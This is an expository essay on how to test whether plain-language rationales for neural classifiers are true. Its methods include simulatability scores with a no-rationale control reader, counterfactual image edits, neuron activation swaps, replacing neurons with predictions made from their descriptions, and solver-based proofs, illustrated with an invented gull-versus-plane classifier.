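Suppose we are given this rationale for a classifier that sorts photographs into gulls and planes: "The network answers 'gull' when something white stands out against blue, and 'plane' otherwise." We can test it the same way whether it came from neuron descriptions, circuits or edited images. If it is true, we should be able to use it to predict the network's decisions on new photographs, and how those decisions change when we alter the photographs or the network. For small networks, we can also try to prove that a rule has no exceptions.

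These tests work only if the rationale is worded definitely enough to be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to". One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. A less drastic remedy is for whoever writes the rationale to settle doubtful cases, such as whether a grey gull above a pale sea counts as white against blue, before anyone looks up the classifier's answers. Otherwise the wording can be stretched to fit those answers.

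### Predicting decisions on unseen inputs

The simplest test is to give a reader the rationale and some unseen photographs, ask what the classifier will answer for each, and count the correct predictions. Researchers call this simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model makes the predictions.

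Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this test for text classifiers in *ConSim*, with a language model as the reader. The reader first gets a description of the task and a global explanation, which lists the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees some examples with the classifier's decisions, and predicts the decisions on new texts. In some versions the examples also come with explanations, but the new texts never do, because an explanation could give away the answer. For instance, anyone who reads "because of its feathers" can guess that the classifier answered "gull". A network-level rationale avoids this problem if its author finishes it before the test begins, because the same rationale must then serve for every photograph.

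A high score alone is weak evidence that the rationale is true, because a reader can score well without it. Someone who knows only that the classes are "gull" and "plane" can decide what each photograph shows and predict that the classifier will agree. If the classifier is 95 percent accurate, this works about 95 percent of the time. The test therefore needs a second reader, who gets the same photographs and class names but no rationale. Only the difference between the two readers' scores is evidence for the rationale. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates explanations for a classifier of chest X-rays, includes a similar control. A medical model predicts the classifier's answers from the explanation alone, from the explanation and the X-ray, and from the X-ray alone.

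In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a reader can predict a classifier's outputs from the class names alone. They chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet a language model that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do so, it must have predicted at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), presumably because it made many of the same mistakes itself.

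Adding explanations of three different kinds raised the reader's scores only slightly. In one comparison, the classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's main concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another's included "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The reader's average score was 0.712 with either method's explanations. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the reader could not simply solve the task itself.

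We can't tell from these results whether the explanations contained little useful information or the readers didn't use them. The readers were fairly small models that answered without reasoning step by step, and better ones might extract more from the text. One of the four did worse with explanations than without, so repeating the test with several readers is sensible.

Poché and colleagues found that replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" rewards explanations for leaking the names. This replacement is an alternative to the second reader, because anyone without an explanation can only guess. To test it, they added a dummy explanation that only gives the real name of each numbered class, in effect "Class 1: gulls". The dummy outscored every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides.

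### A thousand photographs

To show how to read the scores, we use an invented example with 1,000 unseen photographs and two rival rationales for the same classifier. One is "white against blue", and the other is that the network answers "gull" when it detects feathers. A different reader applies each rationale exactly, and a third reader has only the class names. We sort the photographs by whether the two rationales imply the same answer and, if they do, by whether the classifier was right. The table shows how many of the classifier's decisions each reader predicted.

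| Photographs | Number | Class names only | "White against blue" | "Feathers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales agree, classifier right | 850 | 833 (98%) | 816 (96%) | 816 (96%) |
| Rationales agree, classifier wrong | 50 | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Rationales disagree | 100 | 42 (42%) | 85 (85%) | 15 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 885 (88.5%) | 931 (93.1%) | 861 (86.1%) |

With the rationale "white against blue", a reader scores 93.1 percent, only 4.6 points more than the 88.5 percent from the class names alone. With "feathers", the reader scores 86.1 percent, which is 2.4 points worse than with the class names alone, though it would look respectable without that control.

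The overall scores are close because 850 of the photographs provide almost no test of the rationales. On the other 150, "white against blue" predicts 77 percent of the decisions, the class names 35 percent and "feathers" 30 percent. Only the 100 photographs on which the two rationales disagree, such as white planes in a blue sky and gulls under grey cloud, can be used to choose between them. A rival rationale is always available for comparison, because a language model can write one from the class names alone.

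Of the 50 errors on which the rationales agree, both get 20 wrong, so the network must also be using something that neither mentions. But a score of 60 percent on 50 photographs has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, which would narrow that margin. The scores for each group should then appear separately, because the overall average would no longer describe ordinary data. If the test of the consistency assumption has found different kinds of gull photograph, those need separate scores too.

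A rationale that does well in every row may still name a feature that only accompanies the real cause, as a receding hairline did for old faces. Changing one of these two features and leaving the other alone will distinguish them, but more photographs of the same sort won't.

### Changing the features that the text mentions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the answer for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader predicts what happens when the input changes. For a rationale that covers several classes, the best prediction is about the contrasts between the classes.

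For example, a rationale that simply lists water among the reasons for "gull" implies that removing the water from the photograph of a gull above the sea would reduce gull's lead over both rivals. In the four-neuron network, removing the water reduces the lead over plane but increases the lead over boat, so the rationale is wrong. Because the decision stays "gull", a test that only counted changed decisions would have missed the error.

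GIFT's verification stage automates such edits for one concept at a time. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, used similar edits to expand their earlier test of vision-language models, which explain their answers about pictures. A language model picks out the visual features that an explanation cites. An image editor changes one of them, and a program checks that the change is mostly confined to the right part of the picture. The vision-language model then answers and explains again, and another language model judges whether the new answer and explanation both fit the edited picture. In one case, a model cited a racket's strings as the reason for its answer. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

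The benchmark contains 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects in space. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed about 60 percent of the checks, and the others passed between 44 and 57 percent. None of them is among the strongest models now available, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores. Two people rated 100 of the edits. They agreed with each other on 88, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 83 of those 88. Using a different language model to pick out the features and judge the results lowered Gemini's score from 0.61 to 0.53, but using a different image editor barely changed it.

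In the stricter 2025 version of the test, Ding and colleagues required that changing a feature the explanation treats as decisive should change the output predictably. They dropped this requirement in 2026 because features can back each other up. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights might not change the answer, but the new explanation should no longer mention headlights. A network-level rationale doesn't produce a new explanation for each picture, so we can instead measure whether removing a feature shrinks the lead over the rival class. If it doesn't, we can remove the features in combination.

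Ding and colleagues state that a pass means only that the edits tried revealed no inconsistency. A failure is stronger evidence, provided that the edit worked and didn't disturb anything else. We can check for such disturbance by making a similarly sized edit to something that should not matter.

A rationale can also pass every test of the features it mentions and still be badly incomplete. If the network uses both feathers and harbours to recognise gulls, a rationale that mentions only feathers will pass any test that adds or removes feathers. To find the omission, we have to change something the rationale leaves out, for example by moving the gulls from the harbour to a car park. If this lowers the score for "gull" much more than moving planes in the same way does, the rationale is missing something.

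### Testing the neurons behind the text

When a rationale relies on neuron descriptions, we can also intervene on the neurons. Switching off a neuron shows whether it matters, but not whether its description is right. The experiment in which readers chose neurons to mask had this weakness. Huang and colleagues addressed both questions in their study of GPT-2 XL.

One study sampled 300 neurons whose GPT-4-written descriptions had scored at least 0.8 when GPT-4 evaluated them, which put them in the top 0.6 percent. For each neuron, the researchers collected sentences that fitted the description and sentences that activated the neuron without fitting it. The neurons were active in 64 percent of the cases where their descriptions implied they should be, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the cases where the neurons were active.

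GPT-4's evaluation missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its description wrongly covers "2001" as well. Five random excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the error goes undetected. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and the results on the harder sentences was only 0.1.

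The second experiment tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing only their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues made such swaps in several tasks, such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as little effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had larger effects, so the model did contain neurons that influenced the answer, but the descriptions failed to identify them.

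These results are from 2023, and description methods have improved since. The swap is still a better test than ablation, because it lets us check whether a particular new answer appears, not just whether the old one disappears. In an image classifier, we could copy the "feathers" activations from a photograph of a gull into a run on a photograph of a plane, and check whether the score for gull rises relative to the score for plane by the amount that the weights and the description imply.

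### Replacing neurons with predictions from their descriptions

If a set of descriptions were complete and accurate, we could replace the neurons' real activations with predictions based on the descriptions, and the network would work as before. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model.

Paulo and Belrose first trained a substitute for part of the layer, called a transcoder. Its 32,768 units, only 32 of which are active at a time, are meant to be easier to describe than neurons. An automatic method wrote a one-sentence description of each unit. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then used each description and a passage of text to rate, from 0 to 10, how active the unit should be at the end of the passage. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match each unit's usual range of activations,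 fed the results into the rest of the network and measured how well the network predicted the next token.

Using the transcoder with its real activations already reduced the model's performance to about that of an early version that had seen 25 percent of the training text. When all the activations came from the descriptions, performance fell to that of a version that had seen 10 to 15 percent. Setting the output of this part of the layer to zero did about the same damage, so the descriptions had contributed almost nothing. With a different way of rescaling, the rewritten model performed better than the zeroed one, which suggests that the procedure was partly responsible for the poor result.

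The main problem was false alarms. Llama wrongly marked about 20 percent of inactive units as active. With 32,768 units, that is roughly 6,500 false alarms per passage, when only 32 units are really active. Even a 1 percent error rate would produce more than 300. Rescaling removes many of the false alarms, but also many of the units that Llama had correctly marked as active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that descriptions need to be much more specific, and suggest comparing very similar units to find what distinguishes them.

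An image classifier would be an easier case. For the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, we would have to predict only 2,048 activations per photograph, and the class weights would turn them into decisions. To test a short rationale instead of the full set of descriptions, we could predict only the neurons it relies on and hold the others at their averages. The share of the classifier's contrasts that this reproduces would show how much of the decision the rationale accounts for. Oikarinen and Weng got poor results when they substituted predicted activations, so few current rationales would probably do well. Omissions and false descriptions both lower the score, so it would be hard to pass this test with text that merely sounds right.

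A rationale can pass a test without being true if its writer and reader were trained together. A natural language autoencoder has one component that turns a network's activations into English and another that rebuilds the activations from the English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that for three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. It also points out that this score compares activations and does not check the claims in the text. Because the two components learn together, they could in principle come to use "harbour" to mean white against blue. Paulo and Belrose did not train their writer and reader together, which is a sensible precaution for any rationale.

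### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

All these tests use a finite number of inputs. Logic solvers, programs that either find values satisfying a set of conditions or prove that none exist, can cover infinitely many inputs at once. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a class as a condition on the input that guarantees the network will choose that class.

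To find a condition that guarantees the network's choice of class, researchers can start with a single input, such as a patient's medical record. They write the network as a set of equations and use a solver to check whether this input could receive any other class. The network always gives the same answer for the same input, so the solver produces a proof that it couldn't. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a looser condition that still rules out every other class.

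Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

first neuron = 2x₁ + x₃, or 0 if this is negative

second neuron = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃, or 0 if this is negative

The score for class 1 is the first neuron minus four times the second, and the score for class 2 is the negative of that. For the input (1, 1, 3), the first neuron is 5 and the second is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the network predicts class 1.

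Whenever the first neuron is active and the second is not, as in this example, the score for class 1 is 2x₁ + x₃, which is positive, so the network answers "class 1". In words, the network gives this answer whenever x₂ is no larger than the sum of x₁ and x₃, unless x₁ and x₃ are both zero. This rule covers infinitely many inputs and holds for all of them.

Keeping neurons in the state they had for the original input also makes larger networks manageable, because the solver no longer has to check both states of each one. The older, direct method never finished on networks with more than four layers. With the new method, Kolárik and colleagues could explain decisions of networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons each, and some of their tests used 200 neurons per layer. The networks classified road signs, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. All were fully connected, meaning that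 every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The theory also allows for convolutional networks, but Kolárik and colleagues leave those for future work.

The explanations are often far too long to read:

| Study | Network | Typical size of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labbaf and colleagues | Heart-attack risk, one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 51 conditions, about 4 after thorough simplification |
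| Labbaf and colleagues | Obesity, hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons | 46 conditions, 42 after quick simplification |
| Labbaf and colleagues | Handwritten digits, one hidden layer of 200 neurons | 209 to 67,331 conditions, depending on the method |
| Kolárik and colleagues | Images and medical records, up to 14 hidden layers | Up to tens or hundreds of megabytes |

The heart-attack explanations could probably be put into words, because the inputs have names, such as age and cholesterol level, and four conditions on them fit in a sentence. For the digits, simplification usually ran out of time, and even a shorter formula would still describe the brightness of individual pixels. Kolárik and colleagues argue that people can interpret even very large formulas with the right tools. For example, a program can draw in a few seconds how far a digit's pixels can darken while the formula still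 guarantees its class. The drawing is useful, but it doesn't explain in words why the classifier chose one digit over another.

Each explanation in these experiments grew from one input, and its guarantee holds only within its region, so a rationale for the whole network would need enough regions to cover most of the data. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a decision very close to the boundary could differ from the proven one.

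Proven rules would be much easier to read if they were about neurons instead of pixels. In the gull network, if the metal neuron is at 0 and the feathers neuron is active at least as strongly as the water neuron, the answer is always "gull". Gull then leads plane by 2 × feathers + 2 × water, and boat by 3 × feathers − water + sky. Under these conditions, both leads are positive because activations are never negative. Similar checks should be feasible for the last layer of a full-sized classifier, where the scores are weighted sums and a standard optimisation program can find the smallest lead over each rival that a rule allows. Some rules would fail only for combinations of activations that no photograph produces, and we would need a way to exclude those combinations.

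In words, the rule is "gull, if there is no metal and at least as much feather as water", but the proof covers only the neurons' values. If the feathers neuron actually responds to anything white against blue, the sentence is false of the photographs even though the rule still holds for the neurons. A solver could check the sentence only if someone gave it a formula that defines feathers in terms of pixels.
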